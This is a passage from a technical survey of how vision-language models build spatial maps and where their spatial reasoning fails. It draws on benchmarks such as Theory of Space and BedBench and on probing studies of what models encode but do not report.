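SPACE's walkthroughs required models to join dozens of views into one layout, so a wrong answer didn't show whether a model had misread a view or joined the views badly. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore a set of rooms and write out a map at each step. Comparing these maps with the true layout can show when an error first appeared.

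### The rooms and the questions

The standard scene has three connected rooms, each 6 by 6 grid squares, with four household objects in each. The model is told how many rooms there are and what the objects are called, but not where anything is. Its view covers only the 90 degrees ahead, and only the room it is in unless it stands in a doorway. It explores by turning, looking, and going to objects or doors in view, and it can stop at any point within a limit of 20 steps. It can also query an object's exact coordinates, which counts as much as two looks, but the models rarely did this.

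Zhang and colleagues built 100 layouts, each in a text version and a visual version. In the text version, each view is a list of objects with their rough directions and distances, such as "front-left, near", and the way each one faces. In the visual version, each view is a computer-drawn picture, and the model also gets two reference pictures, one for judging distances and angles and one showing what each object looks like from the front. The team drew the pictures in MLL-Lab's *Theory of Space* dataset in advance, from the starting point and from each object and door, so the model jumps between fixed viewpoints. Because it chooses its own turns, it doesn't have to work out which way it turned by comparing two pictures, as SPACE's models had to.

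After exploring, the model answers nine kinds of open-ended question. For example, it may have to give the direction and distance from one object to another, describe what it would see from an object's position, facing the same way as the object, or list the moves that lead to a given view. In questions about direction and distance, each is worth half a mark.

### Scoring a map

The model writes its maps in JSON, a text format that programs can read. A global map lists every object seen so far, with its facing direction and its coordinates measured from the starting point. A local map lists only the objects in the current view, with coordinates measured from the model's current position.

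The score for the final global map is the average of three parts: which way the objects face, the directions between pairs of objects, and the objects' positions. The position score is (*K*/*N*) × e^(−RMSE/*L*), where *K* is the number of objects on the map, *N* is the number in the scene, RMSE is the typical error in position, and *L* is the typical distance of the objects from the origin. If a map has 9 of the 12 objects, with a typical error of 2 squares in a scene where *L* is 6, its position score is 0.75 × e^(−1/3), or about 54%. The formula is generous, because a map that put all 12 objects at the origin would have an RMSE equal to *L* and still get a position score of 37%.

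Zhang and colleagues also calculate several scores during exploration:

- **Perception** compares the local map with the true view, counting only objects that have just come into view for the first time.
- **Local–global consistency** measures whether the two maps from the same step agree.
- **Stability** is the share of checks in which an object seen earlier is placed no worse than it was one step before.
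- **Self-tracking** measures whether the global map implies the right position and heading for the model itself.
- **Uncertainty** measures whether the model can pick out, on an empty floor plan, the points it hasn't seen yet.

### One episode, with three possible errors

Suppose a model starts at (0, 0), where the first number counts squares east and the second counts squares north. It goes to a chair at (1, 3), turns to face east, and sees a lamp three squares ahead and one to the right. South is to the right of someone facing east, so the lamp is at (4, 2). In simplified form, the global map should now be:

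```
chair: position (1, 3), facing west
lamp:  position (4, 2), facing south
```

A later question asks where the lamp is relative to the chair. The lamp is three squares east and one south, which counts as "east, mid" in the benchmark's categories. The table shows what happens if the model makes one of three errors and then answers from its map.

| Error | Lamp on local map | Lamp on global map | Answer | Mark |
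|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 right, 3 ahead | (4, 2) | east, mid | 1 |
| Misjudges the distance in the picture | 1 right, 2 ahead | (3, 2) | south-east, mid | ½ |
| Forgets that it has turned | 1 right, 3 ahead | (2, 6) | north, mid | ½ |
| Changes the entry after visiting another room | 1 right, 3 ahead | (4, 2), later (4, 4) | east, mid | 1 |

A model loses half a mark whether it misjudges the distance or forgets the turn, so the final score doesn't show which error it made, but the maps do. If the model misjudged the distance, the local map is already wrong. If it forgot the turn, the local map is right but the global map doesn't match it. If the model changes the entry later, its stability score falls, but this answer stays the same because the categories are so coarse.

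### Results in the two worlds

Zhang and colleagues tested each model both when it explored for itself and when it received the views that a rule-based program had collected. The table gives the average percentage score over the nine kinds of question.

| | Text, own exploration | Text, program's views | Pictures, own exploration | Pictures, program's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
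| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 36.8 | 45.6 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| InternVL-3.5 (241B) | 30.6 | 37.4 | – | – |
| GLM-4.6V | 16.8 | 23.4 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| People | 86.7 | – | 96.4 | – |

Every model did better with the program's views than with its own. The program for the visual world, called SCOUT, looks in every direction and then goes through the next door. It covered the rooms in about 9 steps. People needed 9.8 steps in the visual world, while the models' averages ranged from 13.6 for Gemini to 19.6 for Claude. GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw one, often before it had finished exploring the room it was in. In the text world it averaged only 11.4 steps, but it often stopped before it had seen enough.

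In the table, the views for the text world came from a more thorough program than those for the picture world, one that chose views to pin down each object's position. Zhang and colleagues also ran SCOUT in the text world, which allows a fairer comparison. With SCOUT's views, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% from text and 57.1% from pictures, and Gemini scored 86.7% and 60.5%. Poor exploration can't explain these gaps of 26 to 27 points, and the layouts and kinds of question were the same.

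People did better with the pictures than with the text, so the pictures evidently contained enough information. Only three people took the test, on five scenes in each world, but their lead over the models in the visual world is too large for the small sample to matter much.

In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini the true map before asking the questions, and both models scored about 95% in both worlds. They could answer nearly all the questions once they knew where things were and which way they faced, so their low scores with pictures came from not having a correct map.

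The text world does some of the mapping for the model, however. In the example, the text would describe the lamp as "front-slight-right, mid", which fits only one grid square. Other descriptions are less exact ("front-left, mid" fits three squares), but a second view can often identify the right one. With pictures, the model has to estimate every position and reconcile estimates that don't quite agree. The text world hardly tests this skill, so a model could do well there and still be bad at combining uncertain views. The gap between the two worlds therefore doesn't measure only misreading.

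### Misreading, combining and forgetting

The next table gives the map scores, in per cent, for the two best models after their own exploration. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for facing direction and the second for position.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, pictures | Gemini 3 Pro, pictures | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 33.5 / 72.4 | 43.8 / 68.5 | 100 / 86.8 | 99.9 / 88.2 |
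| Local–global consistency | 57.9 / 58.7 | 52.9 / 68.3 | 96.4 / 86.0 | 91.6 / 84.8 |
| Stability | 65.4 / 56.4 | 61.8 / 62.0 | 96.7 / 67.6 | 90.8 / 67.7 |
| Self-tracking | 93.3 / 64.7 | 98.8 / 73.9 | 98.0 / 86.7 | 99.9 / 85.2 |
| Final map | 20.2 / 42.0 | 32.2 / 62.5 | 91.0 / 75.1 | 92.5 / 75.5 |
| Uncertainty | 53.7 | 70.2 | 64.5 | 79.2 |

The models usually misread which way an object faced when they first saw it. GPT-5.2 got this right for 33.5% of newly seen objects and Gemini for 43.8%, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. This probably explains why they struggled with perspective taking, where the model has to imagine facing the same way as an object. Both scored 36.7% on those questions with pictures. With text, which states the direction, GPT-5.2 scored 70.5% and Gemini 79.2%. Higher-resolution pictures didn't improve performance.

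They read positions much better. GPT-5.2 scored 72.4% for the positions of newly seen objects, but only 42.0% for positions on its final map. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses largely to unstable maps, in which the model replaces correct entries with wrong ones. GPT-5.2's stability score for position was 56.4%. A model that forgot its map and re-estimated every position at each step, with errors of the same typical size, would pass about half of the stability checks, so this score suggests that GPT-5.2 kept little from one map to the next.

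But incomplete exploration also lowers the final score, because the formula counts objects that the model never saw. Results on one of the nine kinds of question suggest that this matters a lot. It asks for the coordinates of a list of objects, which is much the same task as writing the map. With pictures, GPT-5.2 scored 43.4% on it after its own exploration and 64.8% with SCOUT's views, so a better route recovered most of the loss. Forgetting may still have contributed, since GPT-5.2's own routes were nearly twice as long as SCOUT's. Gemini explored more methodically and had little to recover, and its score rose only from 63.5% to 67.2%.

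The self-tracking scores show another way that misread views can damage the map, with errors building up over a route. With pictures, both models almost always reported their facing direction correctly but were less accurate about their position. A model moves by going to an object in view, so if it gets the distance to that object wrong, it also gets its new position wrong and will misplace whatever it views from there. Zhang and colleagues, however, don't consider these position errors a main bottleneck.

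With pictures and the program's views, going from two rooms to four lowered GPT-5.2's score from 59.3% to 52.6% and Gemini's from 58.3% to 56.2%. Most of the loss relative to text was therefore already present in the smallest scenes. If combining views were the main difficulty, scores should fall sharply as the number of rooms grows, so these results suggest that misread views are the larger problem.

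### Updating the map when objects move

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models revise a map that has become wrong. After the first exploration, they secretly moved or turned four objects, and the model had to explore again and report the changes. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both had F1 scores of about 98%. With pictures, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% on moved objects and 14.3% on turned ones, and Gemini scored 82.5% and 23.9%. GPT-5.2 also kept exploring for an average of 6.2 steps after seeing the last changed object with pictures, compared with 0.6 with text.

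The researchers call keeping outdated entries "belief inertia". With picture input, GPT-5.2 left the old facing direction on its map for 68.9% of the turned objects, and Gemini did so for 51.1%. The figures were 5.5% and 7.9% with text input. But a model that can't see which way an object faces has no basis for changing the entry, so these results may be further evidence of misreading.

The results for moved objects are better evidence of a failure to revise, because the models could read positions fairly well. For these objects, the inertia score is positive when a model's new estimate is wrong in the direction of the old position, and errors count for more when the estimate is close to that position. Suppose the lamp moves from (4, 2) to (7, 2) and the model now puts it at (5, 2). The estimate has changed, but its error points back towards the old position. Errors in random directions would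 average about zero. With pictures, GPT-5.2 averaged 34.7% and Gemini 14.4%, compared with 12.5% and 5.7% with text. But a model that overlooked the lamp in its new place would also leave the old entry unchanged, so even this measure doesn't fully exclude misreading.

### Whether a model uses the map it writes

A written map helps explain a model's answer only if it is related to how the model produced that answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models with better maps of a scene also tended to answer more questions about it correctly. They averaged five runs of the map test for each sample to reduce noise. With pictures, the correlation was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini. With text, it was 0.42 and 0.47, respectively. Based on the squares of these correlations, map quality accounts for about 17% to 42% of the variation in task scores.

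Map quality predicts success only moderately. Part of the correlation may be built into the test, because one of the nine tasks asks for coordinates directly. Poor exploration could also lower both map quality and task success, even if the model never uses a map to answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that the correlation doesn't prove causation, and they treat the map as a diagnostic signal.

They also had the models write the map just before answering, which lowered scores slightly. If the models had already been answering from a map as good as the one they wrote, writing it down should have made little difference. The researchers conclude that a model's internal picture of the rooms is richer than what it writes. Another possibility is that the model has no complete map and goes back to the relevant views for each question. If the chair and the lamp appear in the same view, for example, it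 can compare them without knowing where either is in the building.

A benchmark with newer models provides some evidence for this second explanation. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models explore photographs of real rooms while keeping only the first picture and the eight most recent ones, then asked them for a map. GPT-6.1 Terra correctly located 91.4% of the objects whose pictures it still had, but only 14.6% of the others. Its score on the benchmark's questions fell from 78% to 26% when the relevant pictures were no longer available, mostly because it declined to answer. Terra apparently worked out positions from the pictures when it needed them and stored little else. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell only from 87% to 83%, so it must have kept most of what it needed in some other form.

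Results on the same benchmark suggest that the best models have become much better at building a layout from pictures. When Liu and colleagues showed models the views along an ideal route, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.6%, compared with 82.5% for people, although the models also received their exact position at each step and the people did not. The questions differ from those in *Theory of Space*, so the scores don't measure progress directly, but the low scores with pictures in that paper may no longer apply to the best models.

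### Writing the map as a task of its own

A model may see an object, remember it and still leave it off the map. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) measured this by extending the method of *Theory of Space* to simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools. In one condition, a program stored the map and the model only had to report changes. In the other, the model had to keep track of everything itself and write out the whole map every ten steps. The researchers made each request for a map in a copy of the conversation, which they then discarded so the model couldn't reuse an earlier map.

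When the program stored the map, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recorded 77% of the objects it had seen. When it had to write the map from memory, its final map had only 43% of them. Across repeated requests, it wrote down 55% of the objects at some point and kept about three quarters of those in the final map. The entries it wrote from memory were more often correct than those in the stored map (92% against 70%), so it may have left out uncertain entries. Gemini 4 Argon recorded 90% with the stored map and 88% from memory. The comparison between the two models isn't quite fair, because the researchers switched off Claude's extended reasoning but left Gemini's on a low setting.

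The way researchers ask for the map also affects what models write. In pilot runs with Qwen models, a fixed JSON format led to endless lists, including one of 100 chairs for a room that had 20. When asked for the map and the next action in separate requests, the model invented many objects, and only 53% of the map's entries were correct, compared with 74% when it gave both in one answer. La Malfa and colleagues therefore dropped the fixed format and asked for updates to the stored map together with the next action. *Theory of Space* uses JSON, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro evidently handled in the text world, where their final maps scored about 80%. For weaker models, a bad map could partly reflect trouble with the format.

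## Looking for the answer inside the model

A model may answer using information that never appears on the map it writes. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can look for that information in the model's internal signals, usually with a probe like those in the *Grid2Matrix* experiments.

### How to build a probe

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, gave models seven very easy visual tasks, such as telling whether two circles overlap. GPT-4o and three other leading models of the time averaged 58% on this benchmark, called BlindTest, where guessing would get 24%. To find out whether models had failed to see the shapes or failed to report them, the researchers built a probe for two small open models, Phi-3.5-vision and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision:

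1. They froze the model, so that nothing in it could change while the probe learned.
2. They ran 11,100 pictures of two circles through the vision encoder and averaged the numbers for all the patches, which gave one list of numbers per picture.
3. They trained a small classifier on 8,880 of these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "overlapping" if the total is high enough. Training changes only the weights.
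4. They tested the classifier on 1,110 new pictures, after using the remaining 1,110 to choose its best version.

They did the same for a task of counting how often two lines cross (never, once or twice). The probes were at least 99.4% accurate on both tasks. The models scored 73% and 84% on the circles, and 33% and 38% on the lines, where chance is 33%. The probes did just as well after the projection, the step that converts the encoder's output into a form the language part can use. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the language part received the information but failed to put it into words.

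However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled pictures. A probe trained on circles that almost touched could also classify circles that were farther apart or overlapped more, but one trained only on those easier pictures did badly when the circles were close. The language part may never have had comparable training on small gaps.

### Where the information gets lost

The encoder and the projection come before the language part, so researchers can place probes at each stage and see where scores fall. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did this with several open models. The table shows the percentage scores for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The first three columns of scores come from probes, and the last from the model's own answers.

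| Task | Guessing | Encoder | After projection | Language part's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | 6.6 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting one to four objects | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

For dog breeds, nearly all the loss happens in the language part. Chandhok and colleagues blame the training that joins the vision and language parts, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's examples at that stage were about dog breeds.

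Fu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. According to Zhang (2026) in *Seen but Unsaid*, they found that direct readouts of the encoders did better than the full models on tasks that depend mainly on vision, and they blamed how the language component used the visual information.

On the spatial task, by contrast, the model's answers are more accurate than the encoder probe. The probe must have missed information that the encoder passed on, because a larger LLaVA-1.5 answered 74% of these questions correctly, while a language model without the pictures scored 25.6%. Chandhok and colleagues instead infer that the encoder loses the arrangement of the objects and that the language part makes up for some of the loss, but the language part can't restore a layout that the encoder has lost.

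Averaging all the patches may have blurred the positions. The probe also didn't receive the question. If a cat is to the left of a dog, the answer is "left" or "right" depending on which animal the question asks about. A probe that detected only that the animals were side by side would score 50% by guessing between those answers. All eight encoder probes scored between 47.0% and 50.5%, so the missing question alone could explain their scores. A low probe score is weak evidence that a model has not encoded something.

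### Estimating how many errors had the evidence available

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a model had the necessary information when it gave a wrong answer, which comparing average scores doesn't show. The study tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL on 6,074 photographs, with questions about the colour, material or shape of an object, such as the colour of a traffic light. The model had to reply with only one option from a list.

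The VELens probe examines the visual tokens inside the language part of the model. These tokens come before the question, so they can contain only information from the picture. At each layer, the probe converts the signal at each token into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. For example, if the correct colour is yellow, and "yellow" ranks above nine of the ten other colours, the token scores 0.9. The probe averages these scores over the area of the object, and a small classifier combines the averages from all the layers. A second probe uses the model's attention to check whether the model has located the object.

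The probe counts the evidence as present if it detects both the object and the correct attribute. The estimated share of unused evidence is then simple:

share = wrong answers where the probe detects the evidence / all wrong answers

This came to 84.4% for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. But the probe can miss evidence or detect evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds. They altered each picture in two ways that didn't change the right answer. One version had noise over the object, which made the evidence weaker. The other had blurred surroundings, which made the object stand out.

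Let *d* be the share of errors in which the probe detects the evidence in the original picture, and *m* = 1 − *d* the share in which it doesn't. Let *m*₋ be the share it misses with noise, and *d*₊ the share it detects with blurred surroundings. The true share *μ* of errors with the evidence available is then within these limits:

1 − *m*/*m*₋ ≤ *μ* ≤ *d*/*d*₊

In an invented example, the probe detects the evidence in 72 of 100 wrong answers. It detects the evidence in 30 with noise and in 80 with blurred surroundings.

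- **Lower bound:** Suppose that when the evidence is truly absent, the probe reports nothing at least 70% of the time. Then at most 28 / 0.70 = 40 errors can lack the evidence, because more would have produced over 28 misses. At least 60 errors had it.
- **Upper bound:** Suppose that when the evidence is truly present, the probe detects it at least 80% of the time. Then at most 72 / 0.80 = 90 errors had it.

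The method rests on these two suppositions, which Veikherman and colleagues call probe dominance. They reason that noise removes the evidence only partly, so the probe should report evidence as absent at least as often when it is truly absent as when it is obscured by noise. Likewise, the probe should detect evidence at least as often when it is truly present as when it is obscured.

The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bounds are not very informative, because blurring the surroundings hardly changed what the probe detected.

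Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody knows which errors lacked the evidence. The published figures imply that noise raised the share of misses to about 69% for LLaVA and 77% for Qwen. The lower bounds therefore hold only if the probe gives a false alarm in at most 31% of LLaVA's errors that lacked the evidence, and at most 23% of Qwen's.

False alarms could be more common if the probe picks up associations. For example, a signal for "banana" might favour "yellow" even if the model never registered the colour. Noise that hides the colour also tends to hide the banana, so the noisy pictures would understate how common these false alarms are. If the true rate were 50%, the lower bound would fall to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen, so the conclusion that most errors involve unused evidence is safer for LLaVA.

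A further experiment suggests that the probe measures something relevant to the answer. The researchers made the model pay more attention to the object at every layer, without changing the picture. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected the evidence and 12% of the others. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and the researchers had to tell the model where the object was.

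The 84.4% and 70.0% figures don't apply to spatial tests. Veikherman and colleagues point out that detecting a cat and a dog separately doesn't establish that the cat is to the left of the dog, so the probe would need extending to cover relations. Both models are also small and had no chance to reason before answering.

### Reading the slant of a surface

Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, probed for a spatial quantity, the slant of a surface. Their pictures show two flat, polka-dotted surfaces that meet in a fold, with no shading or outline. The dots look more squashed the more a surface slants away from the viewer. The model has to give the slant as an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, negative for a valley and positive for a ridge.

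People underestimate such slants, but their estimates rise with the true angle, and they tell valleys from ridges about 86% of the time. Models mostly repeated a few values, such as 0 or 45 degrees, whatever the picture showed, and four labelled examples in the prompt didn't help.

The researchers then trained probes to predict the slant from the visual tokens that enter the language part of three open models. The probes reached an R² of 0.83 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.89 for both LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always predicting the average. They gave more than 330 different angles for 400 pictures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode the slant but can't express it.

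These scores are less impressive than they look, because the valleys had slants from −75 to −26 degrees and the ridges from 10 to 59. A predictor that used only the type of fold, and always output the average slant for that type, would reach an R² of about 0.93. A separate Qwen probe for steepness, regardless of the fold's direction, scored 0.99, which is better evidence. Another probe distinguished valleys from ridges 96% of the time, and steepness and fold type together largely determine the answer.

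The researchers suggest that models fall back on round numbers because they produce numbers as text. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models also scored about 50% when they only had to choose between "valley" and "ridge".

Training Qwen on 2,000 labelled pictures reduced its average error from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees and raised its accuracy on valleys and ridges from 50% to 96.8%. The probe's average error had been 14.5 degrees, so the model's signals held more information about slant than the probe had extracted.

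### Comparing two pictures

Mental rotation and several other spatial tests require the model to compare figures. Zhang's *Seen but Unsaid* studies a simpler comparison, in which the model matches a shape or point marked in one picture to one of four candidates in a second. The experiments used two kinds of readout. The first is a probe at the position where the model produces its answer, which can use only the information available there. The second compares the visual tokens at the marked place with those at each candidate, so it is given the relevant locations in advance.

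The table gives approximate percentage scores for Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would get 25%.

| What the model has to match | Model's answers | Probe at the answer position | Readout that knows where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a squiggle | 41 | 64 | 100 |
| Points in two views of the same scene | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Parts of different objects of the same kind | 44 | 43 | 60 |

The perfect score for squiggles is misleading. The copies are identical pixel for pixel, so a readout pointed at the right locations can match them without the language part of the model. An earlier study by Shahgir and colleagues used such a readout on the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. The readout scored 74.2%, 45 points above the model's own answers (29.0%). In Zhang's test of the same model, the probe at the answer position scored only about 5 points above the model's answers.

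For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap on squiggles is real, since it remained at 21 points after a correction for any preference for particular letters. To test whether the model used the signal, Zhang removed it or made it two or four times stronger. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The model apparently contained more information about the match than its answers reflected, but the signal the probe read had no effect on those answers. The edits also made no difference for two views of the same scene, where the model was mostly right, so a readable signal may play no part in correct answers either.

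When the task was to match parts of different objects, however, the visual tokens contained useful information, but the probe at the answer position did no better than the model. This means the missing step was the comparison. In these models, 16 to 32 attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, do much of the comparing for squiggles. Scrambling these heads' attention lowered Qwen's accuracy on squiggles from 41% to about 23%. Training only these heads, which make up 0.02% of the model, on 2,000 examples of matching parts raised its score on that task from 43% to 71%.

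### What a readable signal doesn't prove

A probe learns from labelled examples, so one with enough capacity could learn to solve the task from the raw picture, and its success would not be evidence about the model. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and also test them on less processed input. In the slant study, the probe for steepness scored 0.03 on the patches before the encoder's first layer and 0.99 after that layer, so the encoder must have done much of the computation needed to extract steepness.

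Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes with randomly shuffled labels to check that a probe can't succeed by memorizing. But a probe that has to classify new pictures should fail with random labels in any case, so the check can reveal a faulty set-up but can't show that the model can do what the probe has learned to do.

A readout can also score well by using side cues instead of the scene. In one of Zhang's tests with the model InternVL3.5-8B, the readout that was given the relevant locations scored 80.4%. It still scored 78.0% when everything except the drawn markers was grey, so its score depended little on the scene. Zhang then measured it again without markers. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), which probes models for spatial relations, combines shuffled labels with five controls that alter or remove the image, since a probe that still succeeds without the image can't be relying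 on it.

Even a probe that passes these checks may read a signal that the model cannot use. The probe was trained to read that signal, but the language part of the model may never have learned to respond to it. The best test is to edit the signal, since a change in the answer shows that the model uses it. A lack of change is less conclusive, because the model may hold the same information in another form.

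### Missing ability or unreadable input

A model may encode information that it doesn't use. Whether this counts as a missing ability depends on what the information is. It may be a fact about the input, such as the position of an X in a grid, or the result of the spatial operation, such as the X's position after a quarter turn.

If a model has encoded the right answer but reports a different one, it has done the spatial reasoning, and its score understates its competence. The squiggle results come closest to showing this, because the probe could often decode the right match at the point where the model answered.

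If the model contains the input fact but not the answer, it may be unable to access the fact, or it may access it but lack the operation needed to work out the answer. The first explanation is more likely when increasing attention to the object corrects the answer. In that case, the encoder has encoded the fact but the language model hasn't retrieved it, which from the outside is still a failure to read the input.

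When the model needs training on thousands of examples, it is more reasonable to say that it lacked an ability, even if every necessary fact was available. Under Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, the model's poor comparison of parts is also a lack of ability, because the fault lies in the same heads that match squiggles. But the missing ability is narrow, since training a tiny part of the model largely fixed the problem.

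For a spatial test, researchers would therefore need one probe for the positions in the picture and another for the answer. If the probes could recover the positions but not the answer, and the model had enough opportunity to reason, the fault would probably be in its reasoning. BedBench, a test in which models count coloured blocks, also includes a probe.

Outside researchers can't look inside GPT-4o, whose failures on SPACE started the argument, or the closed frontier models of 2026, because their developers don't release the weights or internal signals. In the slant study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed in much the same way as the open models. Their answers had an R² of at most 0.16, and their accuracy on valleys and ridges was close to chance. But similar answers can have different causes, so this doesn't show that the closed models had encoded the slant.

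Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues argue that if the encoders of small models contain enough information, those of large commercial models probably do too. That is a reasonable guess, but the language part of a larger model may use the information better. On squiggles, the gap between Zhang's probe and the model's answers was smaller in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 8-billion-parameter one. The share of errors in which two small models had the evidence but didn't use it is therefore a poor guide to the share in a frontier model.

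## Counting coloured blocks in three dimensions

Zhang found gaps between what models' signals contained and what the models answered, but researchers need several controls on the same items to find the cause of such a gap. Le-Duc, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, ran such controls on their benchmark, BedBench. Most of it uses 100 computer-drawn objects, each built from 10 to 15 cubes in up to twelve colours. The model sees each object in two pictures, both taken from above, from opposite sides. A cube at the front left of one picture is therefore at the back right of the other, if it is visible there.

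The researchers tested twelve open models with up to 35 billion parameters and four frontier models: GPT-5, Grok-4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The frontier models came out between August 2025 and March 2026, so the newest models of late 2026 are missing. Thirty people each answered one question from each of the thirteen tasks. The table shows scores as percentages, and the last column is the best score possible from giving the same answer every time.

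| Task | People | Best model | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all the blocks | 76.7 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Count the different colours | 83.3 | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| Count the blocks of each colour | 93.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Name the most common colour or colours | 76.7 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| Count the levels | 70.0 | 77.0 | 43.0 |
| Does the object fit in a box of a given size? | 73.3 | 91.6 | 50.0 |
| Is any column more than three blocks high? | 63.3 | 90.0 | 77.0 |
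| Is any of the object's outlines symmetrical? | 53.3 | 61.0 | 58.0 |
| Do any two touching blocks share a colour? | 86.7 | 67.0 | 51.0 |
| Count the blocks that two objects share and those only one has | 23.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Pick the flat projection that fits (or doesn't fit) the object | 76.7 | 55.7 | 37.3 |
| Pick the view that fits three flat projections | 86.7 | 71.0 | 51.0 |
| Pick a projection for a scene with several shapes | 46.7 | 43.7 | 37.3 |

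The best model overall, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 51.5%, compared with 70.0% for people. Models scored higher than people on four tasks, but each task had only 30 human answers, so the lead is clear only for fitting an object in a box and judging the height of columns.

The gap between people and models is by far the largest for counting the blocks of each colour. Twenty-eight of the 30 people counted every colour correctly. The best model, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, did so for 7.2% of objects, and the four frontier models did so for 1% to 6%.

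### How accuracy falls as more counts have to be right

An answer is correct only if it gives the right number for every colour, and an object has 7.7 colours on average. People would reach 93% if they counted each colour with about 99% accuracy, so a small weakness on single colours could produce a large gap in the total score.

Le-Duc and colleagues measured this effect by calculating how often a model's counts for a random selection of colours would all be right. If a model counts six of an object's eight colours correctly, for example, the chance that four randomly chosen colours are all among those six is (6 × 5 × 4 × 3) / (8 × 7 × 6 × 5), or about 21%. The next table gives the average for the twelve open models, in per cent. The models answered without extended reasoning, either giving all the counts at once or answering a separate question about each colour.

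| Counts that must all be right | Colours in the object, asked together | Colours in the object, asked separately | All twelve colours, asked together | All twelve colours, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9 | 32.7 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 12 | – | – | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Strict scoring lowers the models' results a lot, but they also did badly on individual colours. They gave the correct number of blocks for only about a third of the colours in an object, whereas answering "one" every time would have been correct for 61.5% of the colours. Allowing each count to be off by one would raise the share of correct answers to only 20.9%.

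If each model's errors were independent, the figure for four colours in the object would be about 2% instead of 3.7%. Errors therefore cluster in some objects, so estimates for SPACE that assume independence may understate how often models read everything they needed.

Comparing the two ways of asking is also the first control. If a model can count one colour but loses track of twelve tallies, or has trouble writing out a long answer, separate questions should help. On average, separate questions made almost no difference for colours in the object, although five models improved and seven got worse. They also reduced the share of absent colours that models correctly counted as zero from 78% to 50%, perhaps because asking about red blocks suggests that there are some. Keeping many tallies is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

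### The same blocks as flat tiles

The researchers then drew each object's blocks as separate flat squares in a single picture, keeping the colours but scrambling the positions. The right answer stayed the same. They tested one model, Qwen3.5-27B, without extended reasoning.

| Measure | Two views of the object | Flat tiles |
|---|---|---|
| All counts right | 3.0% | 52.4% |
| All counts right, treating gold and yellow as one colour | 6.0% | 89.8% |
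| Colours in the object counted correctly | 48.2% | 91.0% |
| Average total number of blocks reported (true average 11.4) | 14.9 | 11.5 |

In most of the remaining errors with tiles, the model called a single gold block yellow. It made no errors on the 34 objects without gold. It could evidently recognize the other colours, count small numbers of squares and write the answer in the required form, so difficulty with those tasks can't explain its 3.0% score on the three-dimensional objects. Confusing gold with yellow explains little of that low score, since ignoring those errors raises the score only to 6.0%.

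But unlike the blocks in the objects, the tiles don't hide or touch one another, and the model doesn't have to work out which ones appear in both pictures. The control can't show which of these differences matters.

For colours in the object, the open models' counts were too high 52.7% of the time and too low 14.8% of the time, which suggests that the models count some blocks twice. Adding up the blocks in both pictures would produce the same kind of error, but Le-Duc and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

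*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) showed models photographs of a real scene from two viewpoints and asked how many objects of a certain kind the scene contained. When both photographs showed the same objects, or one showed all of them, a model could give the larger of its two counts without matching objects between the two. When each photograph showed an object missing from the other, the model had to work out which objects appeared in both.

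Accuracy was much lower when models had to match objects across the two views. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 81.5% when both views showed the same objects, 76.7% when only one view showed them all, and 50.0% when neither did. GPT-5.5 scored 70.0%, 69.3% and 38.5% in the same three cases. The pairs that require matching always contain at least two objects, so they may also be harder to count for other reasons. But the drop is large and occurred in all twelve models, so difficulty combining views is a plausible cause of the failure on BedBench.

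### What reaches the language part

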